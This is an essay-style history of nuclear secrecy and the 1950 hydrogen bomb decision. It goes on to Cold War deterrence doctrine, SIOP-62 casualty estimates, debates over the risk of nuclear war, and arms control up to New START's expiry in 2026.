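Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion applies to the plans of 1945 and 1946, when the Soviet crash programme was already under way. Bohr had wanted the Americans and British to approach Stalin in 1944, before they had a bomb to use or give up. They never did, so the failure of the later plans is weak evidence of how Stalin would have responded. He might have refused then too, and he would have known that his allies were telling him something his spies had already reported.

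## Official secrecy and the hydrogen bomb decision

American secrecy about the atomic bomb hid a good deal from Americans but little from Stalin. Critics see such secrecy as one way that rivalry keeps a country from dealing with a danger to everyone. Officials classify information about a weapon because a rival might use what it learns. Only people with a clearance can then judge the danger, and everyone else can argue only about whether the secrets are safe. Whoever controls the information tends to win arguments, because opponents cannot check the facts.

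A rival gives officials a reason to classify information, but the rest of the mechanism depends on who is allowed to know what. If the mechanism works this way, treating a weapon as a national secret changes policy in ways that fear of the rival alone would not. The 1946 negotiations could not show this effect, because American language and Soviet-American relations hardened at the same time.

Concern for humanity can justify secrecy as readily as concern for the nation. Truman at first defended keeping the atomic bomb secret as a way to protect the whole world. On the day the United States bombed Nagasaki, he said on the radio that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world". He said Britain and the United States would keep the secret until they could protect themselves and the rest of the world from "the danger of total destruction", as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear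 Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts. Six days later he ordered the government not to release anything about the bomb's design, production or military use without his specific approval, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian.

### Groves and the facts nobody could check

Groves ran the Manhattan Project by compartmentalization, letting people learn only what their own task required. This rule limits what any one spy can steal, but it also made Groves one of the few people who could see the whole project. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he used that position to add weapon design, security, intelligence and a part in foreign policy to his original responsibility for building factories. They write that he won disputes by pointing to his opponents' ignorance, and that he accused people of carelessness with secrets or even of treason. Bohr, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal were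 among those he discredited.

Groves's forecast of a twenty-year American atomic monopoly shows how secrecy could distort policy. In late 1944 and early 1945, the rules of compartmentalization stifled the objections of Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought that the Soviet Union could get high-grade uranium ore. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last long came directly from Groves. The public also trusted Groves's forecasts because it assumed that he had the most secret information. After the Soviet test of 1949, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted that it had come several months before even the Chiefs' earliest estimate, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack*.

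However, tight control of information does not always produce bad estimates, which is awkward for critics of secrecy. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German bomb project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and that intelligence on the Soviet project failed because nobody had the same central control. The critics' better complaint is that nobody could challenge Groves when he was wrong.

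Secrecy also kept facts from the soldiers who would have had to use the bomb. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities. The committee assumed that the air force would need 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load atomic bombs into aircraft. The Joint Chiefs complained officially that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. A government that cared only about national advantage would surely have told its own planners roughly how many bombs it had, so the contest with Moscow does not fully explain why the secrecy persisted.

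In October 1945 only 17 per cent of Americans favoured control through the UN Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Two years later about 60 per cent believed that the Soviet Union was making bombs in quantity, though it had not yet made one. These polls are weak evidence about secrecy, because people also hold confused opinions on matters that no government classifies, but they show that the public was willing to consider a joint promise of restraint while wanting to keep the secret of the bomb.

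Some officials preferred the public not to know how bad an atomic war would be. In a report quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, the Joint Chiefs warned of a danger to American security from "impressing on our own democratic peoples the horrors of future wars" while people in police states remained unaware of them. This is very close to what Sears had in mind, since the Chiefs treated knowledge of the common danger as a source of national weakness.

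### Restricted data

Congress gave secrecy a permanent legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data that the commission decided it could safely publish.

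With most government secrets, an official must first decide that a document is sensitive. But officials read the law as making restricted data secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government paper, and keeping it secret until the commission released it. Lawyers came to call this "born secret". Disclosing restricted data in order to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

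The rule applied to allies as well as rivals, even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bombs. In an interview published by the Truman Library, R. Gordon Arneson, who advised Acheson on atomic energy, recalled the alarm when an American metallurgist, Cyril Smith, went to Britain intending to discuss plutonium. One of the commissioners (Lewis Strauss, as Arneson remembered it) insisted that this was weapons information. Officials rushed to find Smith, who was hunting grouse in Scotland and had told the British nothing.

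In 1979 the government used the rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources. A judge forbade publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. By then the reasoning behind the rule was weak, since at least five countries had built hydrogen bombs.

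### The debate over the Super

An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. The proposed fuel, deuterium, is a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, saw no limit to the weapon's power except the difficulty of delivering it.

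The committee's majority described a bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing ones and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because the radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of the radius. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore devastates about 100 times the area (1,000^(2/3)).

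Scientists at Los Alamos had suggested the hydrogen bomb during the war, but it became urgent only after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. In a memorandum on 5 October, Strauss urged the other commissioners to make an intensive effort to build it. He later wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive, 1949) that he believed the memorandum had started the debate.

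Very few people took part in the decision. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described in *The New York Review of Books* (1982) how little even senior officials knew. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never learned how many atomic bombs his country had or how powerful they were, and never asked. A senator mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television on 1 November, but no newspaper story followed for nearly three weeks. When reporters wrote about it at length in mid-January, Truman was furious and pressed for a quick decision so he could act before a public debate began.

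Those who did know disagreed sharply, as their papers show. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, set out the views of the commission's five members. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave their own views to the secretary of defense two weeks later.

| | What to do about the bomb | How to approach Moscow | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, six members | Never build it | Set an example | The danger to mankind outweighs any military advantage |
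| General Advisory Committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi | Renounce it if the Soviet Union will do the same | Invite all nations to join a pledge | The weapon is a danger to humanity as a whole |
| Atomic Energy Commission, three members | Do not build it at this time | One member, Henry Smyth, wanted new negotiations | It would add little to American strength and harm American standing |
| Atomic Energy Commission, Strauss and Gordon Dean | Build it if talks fail or cannot be held soon, and if the military agrees | Hold secret talks on controlling weapons of mass destruction | Renouncing it could give Moscow a monopoly, in Dean's view |
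| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out urgently whether it is feasible | No proposal | Moscow must not have it alone |

The six scientists wrote that a weapon of essentially unlimited power was a threat to the future of the human race "which is intolerable". Three weeks later the Joint Chiefs used the same word for a world in which the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Both groups thought the bomb would be enormously destructive, but the scientists were describing the danger the weapon posed to everyone, while the Chiefs were describing the danger its rival posed to the United States.

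But the scientists were still thinking about national security. In the same report they asked for more work on battlefield weapons and for studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs. They also argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union ever used a Super. According to Bundy, Conant opposed the Super partly because he thought the country needed conscription and stronger conventional forces instead. Such people may have found it easier to speak for humanity because they believed the country could safely do without this weapon. If so, their judgement of the military position influenced their framing at least as much as that framing influenced their advice.

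The commissioners told Truman that the radioactivity from a small number of Supers, perhaps ten, might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, and that they hoped to have a tentative answer on this question soon. They also argued against the weapon on grounds of national advantage. For example, a bomb too big for an aircraft could still arrive by ship, which might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union.

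### The pledge that nobody studied

Fermi and Rabi proposed that Truman tell the world it was wrong to begin developing a hydrogen bomb, and that he invite other nations to pledge not to do so. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test from a distance, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb. Since nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, the pledge needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The pledge would not have stopped theoretical research, and a government might have prepared in secret up to a first test.

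Bundy considered this a missed opportunity for what people later called a test ban. He found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, or that the staff of Truman's three-man advisory committee (Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense) studied the idea. The scientists who opposed the bomb kept their advice secret, as they had agreed to do, while its supporters lobbied in Congress, the Pentagon and the White House. Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. Secrecy therefore weakened the bomb's opponents more than its supporters.

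There were other reasons for the neglect. Oppenheimer, who signed the majority's statement, warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the proposals of 1946 would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on those proposals and seen Moscow reject them. Acheson also couldn't understand why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint, and the majority never gave him a good reason.

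Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper straight to Truman, bypassing Acheson and Lilienthal. By 19 January 1950 Truman was saying that it "made good sense". Johnson, Acheson and Lilienthal met him for seven minutes on 31 January. In the best-known account, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice. Bundy attributes this account to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. In another account, published by Oxford University Press, Truman asks what they are waiting for. Either way, Truman had already made up his mind. Nobody had given him a study of whether the Russians might agree not to build the bomb.

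That day, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) presented the work as part of his duty to defend the country against "any possible aggressor". He promised to continue it until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. *Page 4 from Truman* (2023), in the NonPro Archive, describes a letter instructing Lilienthal that officials should make nothing further public without Truman's approval.

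Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, confessed four days before Truman's decision. Bundy thinks the news came too late to affect that decision. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it definitely influenced a second order six weeks later, which turned the work into an all-out programme. The discovery of a spy thus helped speed up work on the weapon, although his spying did not change how dangerous it would be to humanity.

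### Organizations or rivalry

Ken Young and Warner Schilling offer a different explanation in *Super Bomb*, which uses interviews with more than sixty people involved in the decision. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary, they trace the conflict to the distinct interests of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Los Alamos laboratory, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. Schilling's earlier account, *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961), is subtitled "how to decide without actually choosing". Truman's January order fits that description. He told the commission to find out whether the bomb would work, which satisfied the bomb's supporters without formally settling whether to produce it.

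Organizations better explain how the question reached Truman than why he decided as he did. People in the same organization often disagreed. The commission split three to two, and at the State Department Kennan opposed the bomb while Acheson and his closest advisers on the matter accepted it. Arneson recalled that he and the other advisers did not need to persuade one another, because they all thought there was no real choice.

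The timing also supports rivalry as the explanation for the decision. The laboratories had known about the idea for years, and the armed forces had always been interested in bigger bombs, but there was no crash programme until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Rivalry explains why very different officials agreed that Moscow must not have the weapon alone. Bundy, who was highly critical of the secrecy, judged that fear of the Soviet Union had been more powerful than either secrecy or bureaucratic narrowness.

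The scientists' warning that the Super endangered humanity reached Truman in November despite the secrecy, because the commission enclosed their report with its memorandum to him. But he lacked a worked-out alternative to building the bomb or giving it up unilaterally. Secrecy and narrow staff work are good explanations for that gap, but they would be enough to explain the final outcome only if Stalin might have accepted the alternative.

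The Soviet evidence is discouraging. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Nobody had tried such restraint, but Sakharov knew the people who would have responded to it.

Yet the United States could have explored a pledge at little military risk. It tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own less than a year later. The physicist Herbert York compared the programmes and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviet test, they would have had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by a much larger stock of atomic bombs. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's opposition basically correct. Bundy accepted the technical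 argument but thought that no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet lead. The military risk therefore looked larger than it was partly because leaders feared how American voters would react.

### Candor and fallout

In January 1953 a panel of consultants under Oppenheimer advised the government to speak frankly to Americans about the arms race. Bundy drafted much of its report, so his opposition to secrecy was long-standing. That July, Oppenheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that people could not think sensibly about a danger whose size their government concealed. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

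President Eisenhower was interested in telling the public more about the nuclear danger. His staff spent months on speeches under the name Operation Candor, but struggled to describe the danger without only terrifying people. Strauss, who had become chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, resisted disclosure. In December 1953, Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests and that hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT. But he did not say how many weapons the country had, and most of the attention went to his proposal for sharing atomic materials for peaceful use.

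An accident revealed more than Operation Candor had. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

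On 11 March the commission announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" and were well, with no burns. Many of the islanders developed burns in the following days. The boat reached Japan three days after the announcement, and Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves. At the end of the month Strauss suggested that the boat had been inside the danger zone. The commission did not publish the extent of the contamination until February 1955, when it reported that the fallout had threatened the life of anyone unprotected in an area of about 7,000 square miles. By then the American physicist Ralph Lapp had worked out much of this from published information.

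The commission had reasons for caution, because the composition of fallout can give a rival clues about a bomb's design. But it could have disclosed how far the ash travelled without revealing how to build the weapon. Once the public knew, the danger became much harder to describe as purely military. In April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to tests. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars issued a manifesto that mentioned the fishermen and asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species that might die out.

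This is better evidence for the critics than the 1950 decision, because public language changed quickly after a disclosure while the two powers remained rivals. It is still limited evidence about policy, since Stalin's death in 1953 also made negotiation easier. The 1963 test ban moved American and Soviet explosions underground, which greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened people but left both countries free to keep building hydrogen bombs.

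### Who should be allowed to know

The democratic objection to secrecy applies whether or not openness would have prevented the hydrogen bomb. Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed decisions about these weapons to guardians, a small group who claim authority because they know more. Dahl accepted that experts know more about technical matters, but argued that they have no special competence in deciding which risks are worth taking, and for what. In 1949 a physicist could estimate the chance that the Super would work, but training in physics did not qualify anyone to decide whether staying ahead of Moscow was worth endangering humanity. The physicist Robert Bacher, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a similar point in a March 1950 speech quoted in *The Hell Bomb*. He said that democracy depends on informed voters and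 criticized the "fallacy that in secrecy there is security".

Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that weapons which one leader can launch within minutes allow a war to begin without the consent that the American constitution requires from Congress and citizens. She objects mainly to one person's control over the weapons, so her objection would remain even if the government published every document it had.

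Informed voters might not have protected humanity any better. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a 1947 poll in which a majority of Americans were willing to start an atomic war. The American electorate is also only a small part of humanity. Neither the islanders near Bikini nor the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* could vote in the United States. More openness lets more people point out a common danger, but they may still put their country's advantage first.

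Defenders of secrecy reply that some knowledge is itself dangerous. A working bomb design could help many governments, and no later decision can make them forget it. This is a good argument for hiding designs but a poor one for hiding that there is a choice to make. The General Advisory Committee made this distinction in 1949, when it recommended a public statement that could name deuterium as the main source of energy and describe the scale of the destruction, but need not discuss how to ignite the fuel or the role of tritium. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed that general discussion would give away no secrets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted every decision about the bomb classified at the highest level.

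Secrecy can also help rivals cooperate. The political scientist Austin Carson has shown that Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War. Washington knew, but both governments kept quiet, which made it easier to avoid a wider war that an angry public might have demanded. Zaidi and Dafoe qualify their own criticism of secrecy by citing Carson's work, Nixon's opening to China, and the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. Kennedy's private promise to remove missiles from Turkey is another example. A leader who offers a concession privately can withdraw it if the rival refuses, without looking weak at home.

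Private concessions are fragile when they depend on the support of people who do not know about them. In 1943 Roosevelt secretly promised Churchill not to use atomic bombs against anyone without British consent. Arneson recalled in the Truman Library interview that Congress's atomic energy committee did not learn of the agreement until May 1947. Leading senators were appalled, and by January 1948 the administration had persuaded Britain to give up its right of consent.

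In 1949, Dean and Strauss wanted to use secrecy to negotiate a concession with Moscow. Dean proposed telling the Soviet government through secret channels that the United States did not wish to build the Super and that the two countries should begin work on controls immediately. If the Soviets refused, Washington would publish an account of its efforts. The memorandum Truman received that November included the proposal, but according to Bundy, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

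## How nuclear deterrence made mutual destruction a national strategy

By the end of 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and neither could reliably defend its cities against them. Each came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with more harm than the attacker would accept. A government that relies on deterrence protects its own country by keeping weapons ready that could cause a shared catastrophe, which complicates the contrast between national and common survival.

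### Safety through retaliation

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that one bomb could wreck a city and that no defence would stop every bomber. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000. Even the winner of such a war would suffer more damage than any defeated country in history. Brodie inferred that a government would not attack if it thought retaliation likely, even if it wasn't sure. He concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them, and that the United States first had to make sure it could strike back.

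Unlike Baruch's plan, deterrence was something a government could adopt alone while distrusting its rival completely, which must explain much of its appeal.

But owning bombs does not guarantee that a country can retaliate, as Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, argued in 1959. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. If 60 per cent survive a surprise attack, 80 per cent of the survivors work, and 85 per cent of those get past the enemy's defences, 408 arrive. If only 5 per cent survive, 34 arrive. An enemy might accept that risk, and a government that knows its weapons are so exposed will be tempted to launch them early. Strategists call weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate a secure second-strike force. The United States built one by keeping some bombers in the air, putting missiles in concrete silos and, from 1960,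 sending missile submarines to sea.

### The first integrated war plan

In 1960 American officers combined the nuclear plans of the army, navy and air force into a Single Integrated Operational Plan. The first version was called SIOP-62, after fiscal year 1962. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the forces on alert would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 aiming points. Some points would have received two or more weapons because planners wanted a 95 per cent chance of destroying anything that directly threatened the United States.

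In the spring of 1961, the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people their nuclear war plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant to the Defense Department, had drafted the question. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls that the answer was 275 million within hours and 325 million within six months. A second answer added about 100 million in Eastern Europe, at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland and India, and perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. The total, roughly 600 million, was about a fifth of the people then alive.

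Historians have not found the document behind Ellsberg's figure of 325 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China. William Burr (2023) points instead to a June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs, which puts deaths in the two countries at 212 million, including about half the Soviet population. Burr does not explain the difference, but Ellsberg's figure counts deaths over six months, which may account for part of the gap.

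Ellsberg's figures left out the injured and anyone Soviet retaliation would have killed. They also left out deaths from fire, for organizational reasons, although fires would probably have killed more people than blast or fallout. Ellsberg thinks counting fire deaths would have roughly doubled the total. According to an official planning history that the National Security Archive obtained, some commanders asked planners to count fire and radiation damage so that they could assign fewer weapons to each target. Nobody yet knew about nuclear winter. Burr mentions a recent study that projects 5 billion deaths from a large nuclear war.

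The officials who approved SIOP-62 therefore did not believe they were planning the end of humanity. But they did plan to kill several hundred million people, many of them in countries that might have had no part in the war. By Ellsberg's account, China's large cities were targets in the first attacks even if the United States was at war only with the Soviet Union.

Some officials still asked which side would come out ahead in a nuclear war. Burr describes a secret 1958 study in which a committee considered a war that killed 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the communist countries, and concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. The committee's job was to compare the two sides, but it was still applying relative-gains reasoning to a war with almost 250 million deaths.

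In July 1961, President Kennedy heard a briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright (National Security Archive, 2014). "And we call ourselves the human race," he told his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, afterwards. His horror did not change the American nuclear war plan that year. In September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that the plan provided for the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces (*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962*, 1961).

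The plan could not protect Americans either. The Joint Chiefs' June report estimated that an American pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic forces, leaving plenty for retaliation.

### Aiming at weapons or at society

Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, first looked for a way to fight a nuclear war that would kill fewer people. In a speech in June 1962, he proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, American forces should aim to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its civilians. Targeting an enemy's weapons is known as counterforce. According to the magazine introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), the speech caused an uproar because people feared that a limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. McNamara soon emphasized the idea less.

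Counterforce protects a country only if hardly any enemy weapons survive. Later in 1962, McNamara told Kennedy why he had rejected the air force's proposal for a first-strike capability. Burr reports that even with the proposed force, about 100 Soviet long-range missiles would survive in a 1968 war, and those could kill some 50 million Americans.

McNamara came to judge American forces mainly by assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. The US Department of Defense synopsis *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes this as the ability to destroy the attacker "as a viable society" and lists a second aim, limiting damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed. In 1965 McNamara defined unacceptable damage as the death of a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and the loss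 of about two thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

His former officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith published the calculations behind such figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject says the figures were public at the time and that Enthoven's office had probably produced them.

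| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Doubling an attack on the Soviet Union from 400 warheads to 800 would destroy only one more percentage point of its industry. McNamara based his criteria largely on these diminishing returns, because nobody knew how much loss would deter a Soviet leader. In his 1967 speech on *Mutual Deterrence*, he gave slightly different figures, saying that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry. Bundy, his former colleague, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would consider it a catastrophic blunder to let even one hydrogen bomb hit one of their cities. If Bundy was right, McNamara's standard called for far more destruction than deterrence required.

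Assured destruction at least set a limit on how many warheads a country needed. A country that needs 400 warheads to reach their targets does not need more just because its rival has built more missiles, as long as its own weapons can survive them. Counterforce, which targets the rival's weapons, has no such limit, because each new enemy missile is a new target. Suppose a rival has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an independent 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. One warhead per silo leaves 300 missiles, two leave 90, and four leave about 8. If the rival adds 100 missiles, an attacker using four warheads per silo needs 400 more to get about the same result. The rival, seeing thousands of warheads aimed at its missiles, has good reason to build more missiles or to plan to launch them at the first warning of an attack.

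Which side has more weapons therefore matters again, and so does which side shoots first. Missile defence strengthens the temptation to strike first, because leaders who could intercept nine in ten of the 90 surviving missiles might think they could win. This was one reason the superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972.

In practice, the US government used assured destruction more to decide how much to buy than to choose what to hit. American war plans always included large numbers of military targets, and every president from Nixon to Reagan asked for more limited options. Burr finds that the options that planners produced into the 1980s still required large numbers of weapons. A 1967 government report estimated that a Soviet pre-emptive attack could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million in 1968.

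Assured destruction gives neither side much reason to strike first, but it works by threatening to kill civilians. Counterforce is meant to spare civilians, but it can make war more likely, and fallout might still kill those living near the targets.

### The critics

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school, which sees power as central to politics between states, thought governments had not grasped how nuclear weapons had changed war. As Lewis-Jones recounts, he wrote in 1961 that people treated nuclear death as just more of the mass destruction they already knew. A state could fight a conventional war for a purpose because it would usually still exist afterwards, but an all-out nuclear war would destroy what it was fighting for. Morgenthau later described the resulting paradox, in which a government commits itself to using force and is then paralysed by the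 fear of having to do so.

Daniel Deudney goes further, arguing that missiles have made it impossible for even the strongest state to protect its people in the traditional way, by controlling its territory and keeping enemies out. Arming therefore no longer provides the protection that justified it. He proposes deep, verified arms control without a world government. He argues that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and are far more likely to accept mutual reductions than to give a central body decisive military power. Campbell Craig replies that only a world state controlling all nuclear weapons would be enough. Deudney himself expects governments to keep relying on their own arms.

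Morgenthau and Deudney explain why deterrence provides security poorly, but not why governments keep relying on it. Amir Lupovici offered one answer in 2019. In a passage quoted in Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, he defines the securitization of deterrence as legitimizing the strategy "by constructing a threat as existential". A government that prepares to kill tens of millions of people has to persuade its own citizens that an enemy threatens their country's existence. Deterrence then depends on keeping citizens afraid of the enemy, and warnings about the weapons themselves have to compete with warnings about the enemy.

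The 1990s are a good test of this. Western leaders stopped describing Russia as a threat to their countries' existence, yet the United States, Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones suggests that deterrence can be securitized silently, through routines that nobody needs to defend in speeches. That may be true, but the theory is hard to refute if it fits both public alarm and the absence of it.

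His own explanation relies on ontological security, the idea that states need a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety. On this view, confronting a familiar enemy can become a routine that supports a state's identity even as it endangers the state's existence. One of his examples is NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. If he is right, disarmament would threaten a nuclear power's sense of itself.

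This helps explain why Britain and France kept their arsenals when no one seemed likely to invade them. It explains South Africa less well, because South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as its regional wars ended and its government prepared to give up white minority rule, so both its identity and its security had changed. Lewis-Jones also infers the psychological need partly from the claim that survival cannot explain deterrence. But leaders can keep the weapons for the sake of survival, without any attachment to them, if they believe that disarming would be more dangerous.

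### The case for deterrence

Defenders of deterrence can accept nearly everything Morgenthau said about the danger, because they think the danger itself keeps governments from fighting. A leader who attacks a nuclear power risks his own country's survival. By this reasoning, deterrence would work on Stalin and his successors as long as they wanted to stay alive, even if they did not care about humanity or trust their enemies.

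Great powers had fought one another repeatedly for centuries, but the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, despite forty years of confrontation and crises over Berlin and Cuba. Even Craig, who wants a world state, credits fear of nuclear war with restraining them.

Disarmament could also make war more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962, and again in 2009, that governments can destroy nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. In a disarmed world, several countries would keep plans to rebuild their bombs quickly. Any serious crisis might start a race to rebuild, and the first country to finish a few bombs could attack the others or dictate terms. Cheating would also matter more, because ten hidden warheads would give a country a monopoly if its rival had none, but would make little difference if each side had 1,000 secure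 warheads.

Schelling's argument is strong against abolition in a world of hostile states, but much weaker as a defence of large arsenals. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 without setting off the race he described.

Deterrence only partly ties survival to restraint. To protect its allies, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army overran West Berlin. According to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs thought in 1961 that a general war would most likely begin with an American first strike as a conventional fight escalated. Threats also don't prevent false alarms or unauthorized launches, because they restrain only people who are choosing whether to attack. Ellsberg found that Eisenhower had secretly allowed commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington, and that the commander in the Pacific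 had passed similar authority further down. Communications between these levels of command failed about once a day on each link.

### What a record without nuclear war can prove

The Soviet test of 1949 gave the world two nuclear-armed rivals 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each year since, the chance of avoiding one would have been 0.99^77, or 46 per cent. An annual risk of 2 per cent would have lowered that chance to 21 per cent, and an annual risk of 4 per cent would have lowered it to 4 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against an average risk as high as 4 per cent, but weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, a nuclear war within the next hundred years would be more likely than not.

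The absence of nuclear war so far is some evidence that the annual risk is low. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 and 1 per cent were equally likely should now consider the lower one twice as likely as the higher. Only survivors can examine this record, but that matters less than it would if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, because most would have left historians to write about them.

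Nobody can test whether nuclear deterrence kept the peace between the superpowers during the Cold War. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War, and the superpowers' general satisfaction with its results, would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons.

Benoît Pelopidas argues that war was sometimes avoided through luck rather than through anyone's control over the weapons. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have decided differently, which supports Pelopidas. But Petrov reasoned partly that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles. That inference was sound because the Soviet Union could have retaliated after so small an attack, so the episode also supports the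 defenders of deterrence.

Lewis-Jones cites a war game by American researchers about a war over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The result suggests that deterrence may be less reliable once a conventional war has started. It is not an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war, because each round began with a conflict already under way and the players had nothing at stake.

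This uncertainty affects how to judge Sears's theory. Sears counted the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons as a failure because the great powers kept the means to destroy humanity. But if deterrence keeps the risk of war very low, national security policy has provided much of the protection he thought it prevented. If the risk is nearer 1 per cent a year, his verdict looks right.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

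New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

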